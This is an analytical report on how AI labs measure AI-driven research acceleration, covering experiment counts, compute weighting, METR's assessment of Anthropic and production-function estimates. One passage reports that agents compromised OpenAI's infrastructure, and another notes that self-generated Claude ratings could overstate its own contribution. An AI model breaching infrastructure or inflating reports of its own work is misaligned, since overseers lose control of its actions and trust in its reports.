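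OpenAI's compute has grown fast enough to explain a large rise in compute per experimenter. According to OpenAI's *a business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. At that pace, capacity would have grown almost sixfold between January 2025 and August 2026. If the number of active experimenters doubled over those 19 months, compute per experimenter would have about tripled.

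OpenAI could have reported its September all-time high whether the average experiment grew, shrank or stayed the same size. If experiments per active experimenter also tripled, the average size did not change. If they doubled, it grew by 50 percent, and if they rose fivefold, it shrank by 40 percent.

The estimate is rough. The capacity figures include the chips that serve ChatGPT users, and the share used for research may have grown or shrunk. Gigawatts also measure electricity, and newer chips do more computation per watt. This may partly explain why Epoch AI estimates faster growth in OpenAI's computing power, about fourfold a year.

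### The same growth at different exponents

A similar calculation shows how the power weight from the section on intermediate weights changes an apparent speedup. Write each experiment's compute as *c*ᵢ = *ms*ᵢ, where *m* = *C*/*N* is the average and *s*ᵢ is the experiment's size relative to that average. The weighted count is then

*W*(α) = Σ (*ms*ᵢ)ᵅ = *m*ᵅ Σ *s*ᵢᵅ.

If the shape of the size distribution stays the same, so that the share of experiments at, say, twice the average never changes, then the average of *s*ᵢᵅ is a constant *k*. The sum is therefore *kN*, and

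*W*(α) = *kN*(*C*/*N*)ᵅ = *kN*¹⁻ᵅ*C*ᵅ.

If the count grows by a factor *n* and compute by a factor *g*, the weighted count grows by *n*¹⁻ᵅ*g*ᵅ. Suppose a company's count rises fourfold while its compute doubles:

| α | Apparent growth | Growth divided by compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw count) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.33 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 (total compute) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The company could describe the same year as a fourfold speedup, a twofold speedup or, per unit of compute, no speedup. The DataDecide results for choosing between datasets imply the exponent of 0.33, so even a weight with some evidence behind it leaves a large apparent gain.

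The last column equals (*n*/*g*)¹⁻ᵅ, where *n*/*g* is the factor by which the average experiment shrank. In this example, the average experiment uses half as much compute as before. Any growth that remains after dividing by compute growth therefore comes from smaller experiments, whatever the exponent. Smaller experiments could reflect a real gain, for example if an agent made the training code twice as efficient, but they could also mean that researchers replaced ablations with less informative quick tests.

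The formula fails if the shape of the distribution changes, as it probably will when coding agents make small experiments easy to run. In each of these invented cases, the count rises fourfold and compute doubles:

| What changed | Experiments before | Experiments after | Growth at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size halved, same shape | any mix | four times as many, each half the size | 2.8 |
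| More small experiments only | 490 of 1 GPU-hour, 10 of 101 | 1,990 of 1 GPU-hour, 10 of 101 | 3.5 |
| Small tests and one huge ablation | 100 of 10 GPU-hours | 399 of 1 GPU-hour, one of 1,601 | 1.4 |

In the third case, the weighted count grows less than either the raw count or total compute. A reader who knows only those two totals can't work out how much the count would grow under an intermediate weight.

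For a flat count like the one Grendel1209 described, *n* is 1 and the formula reduces to *g*ᵅ. If compute per active experimenter kept growing threefold a year, it would have risen about 32 percent between July and October. The weighted count per person would then have risen 15 percent at α = 0.5 and 32 percent at α = 1. The flat count is therefore weak evidence against a large AI speedup. The 32 percent rise would be equally weak evidence for one, because it would come entirely from extra compute.

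### Why agent use could soar while experiments stay level

The simplest explanation for the gap between agent use and experiments is that OpenAI's research chips were already in full use. An agent that sets up experiments faster can't increase the number of experiments on a fully used cluster unless they get smaller, more efficient or less wasteful. OpenAI wrote in September that compute might become a more important limit as other bottlenecks diminish.

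Researchers may also use most of the extra tokens for other work. OpenAI found that its agents' output grew in every category of task between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. An agent that checks a training run every few minutes uses many tokens without starting a new experiment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October, and warns that runtime is a weak measure of the quality of the work.

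Or the ratio may have stayed level because more people started running experiments. If 100 active experimenters run 20 experiments each in July, the total is 2,000. If they run 24 each in October and 50 newcomers run 12 each, the average is still 20, but the total has risen by 50 percent to 3,000.

Each explanation would leave different evidence. Newcomers would raise the number of active experimenters, and a move to larger experiments would raise the average compute per experiment. If neither number had changed much and the chips were busy nearly all the time, a shortage of compute would be the most likely cause.

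### How the Astra restrictions changed the mix

OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model are a real example of a change in the mix of experiments. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In reinforcement-learning workloads, the only ones the figures cover, GPU allocation fell 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and rose 17.2 percent for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

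OpenAI reported percentage changes instead of GPU-hours, but they are enough to estimate each group's share. If *A* is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and *O* the allocation to other models, then

0.172*O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*,

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models therefore went from about 25 percent of the analysed compute to 11 percent, while the total fell by only 2 percent.

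The effect on an experiment count depends on how much larger Astra-class experiments were than the others. The table assumes that the average experiment size within each group stayed the same.

| Compute of an Astra-class experiment relative to others | Change in raw count | Change at α = 0.5 | Change in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | −2% | −2% | −2% |
| 10 times as much | +15% | +10% | −2% |
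| 100 times as much | +17% | +15% | −2% |

If Astra-class experiments were much larger, restricting the company's most capable model would have looked like an increase in research throughput by raw count. OpenAI also recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter in August. The restrictions may have contributed to that record, but they can't explain the whole trend, because the count had been rising through the year and this shift could add at most about 17 percent to the reinforcement-learning experiments.

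The purpose of the experiments had also changed. OpenAI says that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the Astra-class compute in these workloads went to runs that tested new safety and security measures. The company had just tightened its research environment after discovering that agents had compromised its infrastructure, and had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The week before the August restrictions was therefore unusual, and part of the 59.2 percent fall may have reflected less safety testing. Both an experiment count and a compute total would have included these tests along with attempts to make the model more capable.

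OpenAI's allocation figures for two classes of model show the shift that neither total could show. If OpenAI had also published the number of experiments in each class, readers could have filled in the right row of the table.

### Shares of work and shares of compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision.

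The index weights each task by human working time, so a task that takes 40 hours counts as much as 40 tasks that take an hour each. Suppose a company runs 300 small experiments, each with one hour of human work and one GPU-hour, and ten large ones, each with 40 hours of work and 1,000 GPU-hours. If its AI system leads 180 of the small experiments and none of the large ones, its share depends on the weight:

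| Weight | Led by AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 180 | 310 | 58% |
| Human working time | 180 hours | 700 hours | 26% |
| Compute | 180 GPU-hours | 10,300 GPU-hours | 2% |

If the system also led one of the large experiments, its share would stay at 58 percent by raw count but rise to 31 percent by working time and 11 percent by compute. Anthropic's real figure could likewise correspond to a much higher or lower share of its research compute, depending on which tasks the company gives Claude.

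Claude's share also depends on whether working time means the time people would have needed without AI or the time they actually spend. Suppose Claude leads tasks that once took people 25 of every 100 hours, and supervising those tasks now takes a tenth as long. Claude's share is 25 percent by the old hours but 2.5/77.5, or about 3 percent, by the new ones. An index that used current hours would have the same flaw as current GPU-hour weights, because the time AI saved would reduce its measured contribution.

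The Rundown AI adds that the index relies partly on ratings that Claude generates. If Claude overestimates how much of a task it completed, or how long a person would have taken, the index will be too high. A stable error would distort the index's trend less than its level, but the error could change when Anthropic switches Claude versions.

A share can't measure throughput either, since it could rise while total research shrank. OpenAI's success rate for agents, which The Rundown AI warns against confusing with Anthropic's index, rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October for delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But researchers may have learned to choose tasks that agents do well, which would raise the rate just as a change in the mix of experiments can raise an experiment count.

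Outsiders can check how compute was allocated more easily than they can check who led a task. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as saying that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An inspector can compare logged GPU-hours with the number of chips in a data centre, but must read the work to judge who led the task.

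Shares of compute are easy to misread as shares of effort. Suppose a safety team runs 400 of a company's 1,000 experiments, mostly short evaluations of finished models, and these use 20,000 of its 1 million GPU-hours. The team has 40 percent of the experiments but 2 percent of the compute. A low compute share is therefore weak evidence that a company neglects safety, unless the safety team is held back by a lack of compute. The shares also depend on which runs count as safety research, which could be hard to decide. OpenAI's tests of Astra's new safeguards, for example, were also reinforcement-learning runs on the company's newest model.

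### What a reader needs to check an experiment count

To make its count checkable, a developer would have to publish its definition of an experiment, the number of experiments in each size band, their total compute, the number of people in the denominator and the rule for converting between chips.

The definition of an experiment can change the direction of a trend. OpenAI reports that its researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often, and that coding agents are good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. If agents cut a company's failure rate from 24 to 12 percent of jobs, and researchers resubmitted each failed job until it worked, they would submit about 114 jobs instead of 132 to finish 100 runs. A company that counts submitted jobs would report a 14 percent fall in experiments, although its researchers completed the same work with fewer failures.

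The conversion rule matters whenever a company buys new chips. In the earlier example of a fourfold rise in the count, suppose that chip-hours doubled and the average chip became 1.5 times as fast. Compute then tripled, so experiments per unit of compute rose by a factor of about 1.3, while experiments per chip-hour doubled. A company that reported unconverted hours would appear to have made its research much more efficient just by upgrading its hardware.

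A full disclosure from an invented company might look like this example. The company groups runs that address the same question into one experiment, and counts a person as active if they launched at least one experiment in the quarter. It converts all chips to H100 equivalents, separately for training and generation.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments (average 4 H100-hours) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4.0 |
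| Medium experiments (average 100) | 1,900 | 2,850 | 1.5 |
| Large experiments (average 10,000) | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| All experiments | 10,000 | 34,970 | 3.5 |
| Total H100-hours | 1,222,000 | 1,613,000 | 1.3 |
| Active experimenters | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

The company's experiments per active experimenter rose from 50 to 140, or nearly threefold. Readers can calculate from the full table, but not from this count alone, that compute per experimenter rose by only 6 percent and that the average experiment shrank from 122 H100-hours to 46. The weighted count per experimenter rose 1.9-fold at α = 0.5, using the average size in each band. Readers can also use the table to apply a different weight.

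Readers can also check whether the numbers are possible. The second-quarter total would keep about 740 H100s busy around the clock for 91 days. If the company had only 500 H100-equivalents for research, it must have made a mistake or exaggerated. The total also limits how far the company can inflate its count by splitting experiments. If it divided each large experiment into ten, the large band would be empty and the medium band would gain 1,200 experiments with about ten times the usual compute, which readers would notice.

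An outsider still couldn't tell whether the company had grouped its runs into experiments correctly. An auditor with access to the logs could check this by picking a few hundred experiments at random and asking the researchers what question each was meant to answer.

### What developers could publish without helping rivals

Of the five items, the definition, the denominator and the conversion rule reveal very little that a competitor could use, so developers have no strong commercial reason to withhold them. Readers would learn a lot from them.

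Size bands and total research compute are more sensitive. Rivals could infer from a sudden rise in the number of large experiments that a main training run is near, and they could use a breakdown by type of research to see where a company expects its next gains. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment.

Publishing later or in less detail would reduce some of this sensitivity. A company could publish its bands six months late, or publish only their growth factors. In the invented disclosure, readers could tell from the factors 4.0, 1.5 and 1.2 that any fixed weighting of the bands gives growth between 1.2 and 4.0, but not how many experiments the company runs. Alternatively, the company could publish the growth of the weighted count at a few exponents, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and let an auditor confirm the calculation.

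Chan and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI governance organisation GovAI, recommend that governments set up systems for confidential reporting. They list the distribution of compute as a promising metric to report, and suggest that governments could publish industry-wide aggregates. They also think some metrics should go only to third-party auditors or key government decision makers. A developer could report its size bands in the same way, since the scheduler's log holds most of the data needed for both the bands and the compute distribution.

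Aggregates protect companies less well when few companies report. If three developers report their research compute and a government publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure and learn the combined total of the other two. With only two developers, each would learn the other's figure. Publishing only the growth of the aggregate, rounded and with a delay, would make these figures harder to work out. It would also hide a sudden acceleration at one company, the event governments most want to know about, so governments would need to see the separate figures.

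Auditors can also make secrecy less damaging by describing what they had to leave out. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An auditor of experiment counts could confirm that a company had followed its definition and that the bands added up to the logged compute, while keeping the bands private. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to what its internal risk-assessment teams have, and to have those evaluators monitor metrics such as the ones it published.

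Developers have also recently changed their views of what they can share. In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that "labs rarely share this kind of data". Pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be, so publishing it is probably at least as sensitive as publishing a delayed count of experiments by size.

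## How much of a speedup can be credited to AI

Even if a developer chose sensible weights and published all its size bands, readers still wouldn't know how much of the growth in its weighted count came from AI. Companies tend to hire researchers, buy chips and give staff better AI systems at the same time, and each of these can raise the count. OpenAI's counts, for example, rose while its compute was also growing quickly. To estimate the *AI-attributed speedup*, the part of a rise in research pace that AI assistance caused, an analyst has to work out what the extra compute and staff would have achieved without that assistance.

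### A production function for research

Economists use a *production function* for problems like this, which is a formula that gives the output for any quantities of the inputs. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a simple one for AI research in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research pace ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵,

where *L* is labour and *C* is R&D compute. Labour here means how fast the staff work. If AI helps them as much as doing everything at four times the speed would, including meetings and thinking, then *L* rises fourfold. With the same compute, the pace of research rises by a factor of 4⁰·⁵⁵, or about 2.1. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

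Suppose a company's research pace doubles, and its R&D compute also doubles relative to trend (for example, it grows sixfold in a year instead of the usual threefold). The extra compute accounts for a factor of 2⁰·⁴⁵ = 1.37. That leaves a factor of 2/1.37 = 1.46, which is the most that AI can have contributed directly.

Some of the remainder may come from hiring. If the company also had 20 percent more researchers than its trend predicted, they would account for a factor of up to 1.2⁰·⁵⁵ = 1.11, leaving 1.32 for AI and anything else the analyst hasn't measured. Greenblatt thinks adding people is much less useful than making existing staff faster, so hiring probably contributed less than this.

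The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for either input, and the choice makes a large difference to the remainder:

| Exponent on compute | Factor from doubling compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| 0.45 | 1.37 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 1.23 |

Reporting these factors is safer than turning them into percentages. The pace would have been 1.46 instead of 2 without the extra compute, and 1.37 without the extra labour, so compute seems to account for 54 percent of the increase and labour for 63 percent. These shares add up to 117 percent because each input makes the other more useful. Analysts usually avoid this problem by splitting the increase on a logarithmic scale, which gives compute 45 percent and labour 55 percent, the same as the exponents.

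### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough public attempt to estimate a speedup from AI is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

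Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

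Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team still concluded, partly from evidence that the public can't see, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

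METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the total speedup is a factor of 2 and the credit is divided on a logarithmic scale, AI contributed a factor of 2⁰·⁸ = 1.74 and everything else contributed 1.15. If the total speedup is only 1.4, AI's factor falls to 1.31. Uncertainty about the size of the speedup therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about how much of it is due to AI.

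METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. One candidate is reinforcement learning. Responding to METR's report in a long-running comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Few people credited that speedup to AI assistance, because coding agents were still poor. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later.

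This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models. It would also make Anthropic's earlier pace look unusually slow, which METR lists as one way its estimate could be too high. METR found that unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a one-time jump, but OpenAI's 2024 change also lasted. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether AI assistance or a new training method caused the change.

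The interview evidence is more directly about experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Forethought's interviewees had predicted this in 2024. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

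Outsiders can't check METR's figure of 80 percent because Anthropic redacted material that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets the extent of the redactions but accepts them in exchange for the report. Anthropic's published wording had also been more reassuring than its private estimate. In August it told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2", while its confidential report, as Brinsa describes it, put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

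### Training compute and R&D compute

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. But a model's capability also depends on the quality of the methods used to train it, and researchers use R&D compute to find those methods, so an increase in R&D compute could still explain the acceleration.

Suppose a company uses ten units of compute for its main training run and ten for research, and both have been growing fourfold a year. The next year, training compute stays on trend and grows to 40 units, but research compute grows to 80, double its trend. The extra research compute would speed up research by a factor of 1.37.

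The growth in R&D compute also affects how much faster AI must have made the researchers. Greenblatt estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs. For overall progress to double with training compute on trend, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. His production function then gives the labour speedup needed:

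| R&D compute relative to trend | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 |
| Twice the trend | 3.0 |
| 2.5 times the trend | 2.5 |

Cotra gets a higher figure than any of these. She gives labour and compute equal weight and assumes that research compute doesn't speed up, so the labour speedup is the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or about 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to roughly 10, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner and each new one takes more work. Her estimate is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but this is weak evidence for it if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute than expected from its trend.

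### Compute that AI makes worth buying

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI is likely to lead the company to buy more compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each GPU-hour becomes more valuable.

The production function shows how many more. Suppose a unit of research progress is worth *v* to the company and a unit of compute costs *p*. The company should keep buying compute until the next unit adds only as much value as it costs:

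0.45 × *v* × (*L*/*C*)⁰·⁵⁵ = *p*.

If *v* and *p* stay the same, *L*/*C* has to stay the same, so when AI doubles labour, the company should double its R&D compute. Its research pace then doubles, and on a logarithmic scale 55 percent of the increase comes from labour and 45 percent from compute.

According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli divides METR's 80 percent in the same proportions, which attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute and leaves 20 percent unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold acceleration would then be a factor of 1.36 from AI multiplied by 1.28 from compute and 1.15 from the unexplained part.

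According to Barlark, METR's report contains only two relevant statements about compute. The first excludes faster growth in training compute. The second is that METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can buy more. One employee reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This supports the view that extra compute had become more valuable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic bought any.

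The weakest assumption is the constant price. A developer that needs more chips for research may have to pay more for them, or take them from training and from serving customers, which becomes more costly as it takes more. If the price of an extra unit rises in proportion to *C*ᵋ, the same reasoning gives AI a share of (0.55 + ε)/(1 + ε) of the combined effect:

| Price of extra compute when R&D compute doubles | AI's share | Compute's share |
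|---|---|---|
| No change | 55% | 45% |
| Rises 1.5 times | 72% | 28% |
| Doubles | 78% | 22% |
| Rises 2.5 times | 81% | 19% |

By this calculation, even if compute accounts for the entire remainder, METR's 80 percent holds only if the price rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. Tadepalli gets the same rate of increase and considers it too steep.

Anthropic might also have been slow to adjust. Chips can take a long time to order and install, so a company that wants to double its research compute may be unable to. At a constant price, AI would account for 80 percent of the combined effect if a company's labour doubled but its R&D compute rose by only about 24 percent. Tadepalli doubts that a leading developer would still be so far from the right balance after a year, because allocating compute is one of its most important decisions.

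The exponent on labour would have to be around 0.9 for the result to come close to METR's. Tadepalli thinks the true value may be below 0.55, because AI companies seem to spend less on research staff than on R&D compute. In this kind of production function, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget in proportion to the exponents. If labour's exponent were 0.4, AI's share of METR's 80 percent would fall to 32 percentage points.

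These calculations show what Anthropic had reason to do, but not how much its R&D compute grew relative to trend. If that growth was close to zero, Tadepalli's argument fails whatever the exponents are. Anthropic could probably publish the growth as a single factor.

The two estimates may also measure different effects. Suppose AI doubles the researchers' speed, the company doubles its R&D compute in response, and its research pace doubles. Without AI but with all the new chips, the company's pace would be 1.37 times the original, so AI made it 1.46 times as fast. Without AI or the chips bought because of it, the pace would be unchanged, so AI made it twice as fast. Causal inference researchers call the first figure the direct effect and the second the total effect.

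Tadepalli suggests that METR may have meant something like the total effect. That would explain the disagreement, since his 44 and 36 percent add up to METR's 80. Forecasting how much faster progress will become as AI improves requires the total effect, because companies will keep buying chips in response. But a government considering a limit on R&D compute needs the direct effect, because the limit would prevent that response. Tadepalli concludes that such limits would slow progress more than METR's figure implies.

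For measuring experiments, the direct effect is easier to defend than the total effect, because crediting AI with extra chips requires showing that the company wouldn't have bought them otherwise. AI developers were expanding their compute quickly long before their agents could do much research. Anthropic's policy threshold also excludes acceleration that comes from extra compute. But an analyst who reports only the direct effect should say so, since it may be much smaller than the total.

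### When labour and compute substitute poorly

In Greenblatt's formula, faster researchers can always make up for a shortage of compute, with diminishing returns. Under the formula, 100 times the labour with no extra chips would make research 13 times as fast. Many people doubt this because researchers would eventually run out of useful small experiments and have to wait for large ones.

A more general formula, the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function, covers both views:

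*Y* = [*aL*ᵖ + (1 − *a*)*C*ᵖ]¹ᐟᵖ, with p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is the research pace, *a* is the weight on labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Greenblatt's formula sets σ = 1. The inputs replace each other more easily when σ is above 1, and when it is below 1 they are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. At σ = 0 the scarcer input determines the output, as with left and right shoes.

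With *a* = 0.55 and no extra compute, faster labour raises the pace of research by these factors:

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 3.55 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.52 | 5.07 | no limit |

The rows differ little when labour doubles, but much more when it rises tenfold. Suppose a team has a fixed number of chips, and AI agents let it set up ten times as many runs, each a tenth of the size. The raw count rises tenfold, but if σ is 0.5, the pace of research only doubles, and further help with setting up runs would add almost nothing.

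The estimates of σ cover nearly this whole range. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it at 2.58 using total research compute and about zero using near-frontier experiments. Greenblatt did not measure σ, but wrote in 2026 that he thought research was closer to σ = 1 than to strong complementarity, at least for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The interviews at Anthropic are some evidence for complements, since a researcher who can test ideas quickly but has to wait for compute would gain a lot from more chips. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that if the inputs are complements, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the price of extra compute rises fourfold with each doubling.

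Complementarity also makes it harder to divide the credit. Suppose labour and compute both rise tenfold, so research becomes ten times as fast. With σ = 0.5, the extra labour alone would have made research 1.98 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.68 times. Multiplied together, these give only a 3.3-fold speedup. The remaining factor of 3 comes from increasing both inputs together, so no calculation can assign it to one of them.

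### Code that people would not have written before

A similar question has come up about code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the real gain. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

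Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up the other half. If coding and other work combine as in Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.5, writing eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

This estimate barely changes with the elasticity between coding and other work, because any elasticity has to be consistent with an eightfold rise in code. If the two were strong complements (σ = 0.5), researchers would have moved most of their time out of coding, so AI would have to make them 23 times as fast at it, and they would be 2.75 times as productive overall. If the two were close substitutes (σ = 3), researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI would need to make them only 4.2 times as fast, and they would be 3.1 times as productive. Kwa thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is unlikely because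 it would require an implausibly large coding speedup. His figure concerns two kinds of labour, so it doesn't settle the debate about labour and compute.

The larger problem is that new code may be worth less than old code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the central figure, 1.83, would reduce it to about 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up writing unimportant code more than important code, researchers would be only about twice as productive.

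AI also leads people to write code they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check and building a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks. He suggests such code might be worth 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. His central estimate, after weighing these problems, is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

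The estimated speedup shrinks at each step from lines of code to better models. With R&D compute on trend, Greenblatt's formula implies that 2.5 times the labour makes research 1.66 times as fast. Training compute contributes a third of overall AI progress, so overall progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

The discount for low-value work also applies to experiments. If a company ran 100 experiments a month before it had agents and now runs 800, the extra 700 are probably ones researchers used to skip. If each of these is worth a tenth as much as one of the original 100, the company is doing the work of 170 experiments. Weighting by compute wouldn't reliably correct this, because some of the skipped experiments may have been large with little chance of success.

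### Trials that would isolate AI's effect

Researchers could avoid many of these assumptions by running a randomized trial. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers could use AI only on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. Today's agents are far better, so the result is weak evidence about current productivity. It still shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect, which is a reason to be careful with polls like Anthropic's.

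METR couldn't repeat the trial later because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. A company could instead randomise who gets the newest model and let everyone else keep the previous one. This would measure the gain from one upgrade. If five upgrades in a row each made research 15 percent faster, together they would make it about twice as fast.

Each team in such a trial should have a fixed quota of GPU-hours per researcher. Otherwise the teams with the better model might ask for more chips, and the trial would mix the direct effect of AI with the effect of extra compute. Fixed quotas also stop one team's jobs from delaying another's.

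The company could also vary the quotas at random, so that some teams had the new model, some had extra compute, some had both and some had neither. Comparing the groups would show whether AI and compute are more useful together. The differences in quotas would have to be large to reveal much about σ. In the example above, doubling labour gives a factor of 1.38 if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 if it is 1, which a noisy trial couldn't tell apart. Cutting a team's compute to a quarter would reduce its pace to 43 percent if σ is 0.5 and 54 percent if it is 1. That difference is easier to detect, but few companies would want to slow their researchers down so much.

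Staggered access, where teams get a new model at different times, is an easier alternative. Suppose two teams each complete 20 experiments a month, counted with fixed weights. Both then get faster chips, but the first team gets the model in March and the second gets it in May. In March and April, the first team completes 30 experiments a month and the second completes 24. Their output rose by factors of 1.5 and 1.2, so the estimated speedup from the model is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. If the second team speeds up by a similar factor in May, the estimate becomes more credible.

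Without fixed quotas, the first team's extra jobs can lengthen the queue for the second team. If the second team then completes only 22 experiments, the estimate rises to 1.36, although the model is no better. If the first team shares code that its agents wrote, the second team benefits too, and the estimate understates the model's effect. Teams should also receive the model in a random order, since a company would naturally give it first to those that expect to gain most.

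The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the trial's design. A raw count of experiments would favour the teams with agents even if those teams only split their runs into smaller ones, so the trial should use weights set in advance or count only the experiments that changed a decision. The best measure would be improvements that hold up at larger scale, but these are rare and can take months to confirm. A trial of a few weeks may therefore show a clear rise in experiments without showing whether the company is making better models any faster.

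A trial with fixed quotas cannot measure the compute that a company buys because its researchers have become more productive. To measure that, an auditor would have to compare the company's budget plans from before and after each new model and ask why the company changed them.
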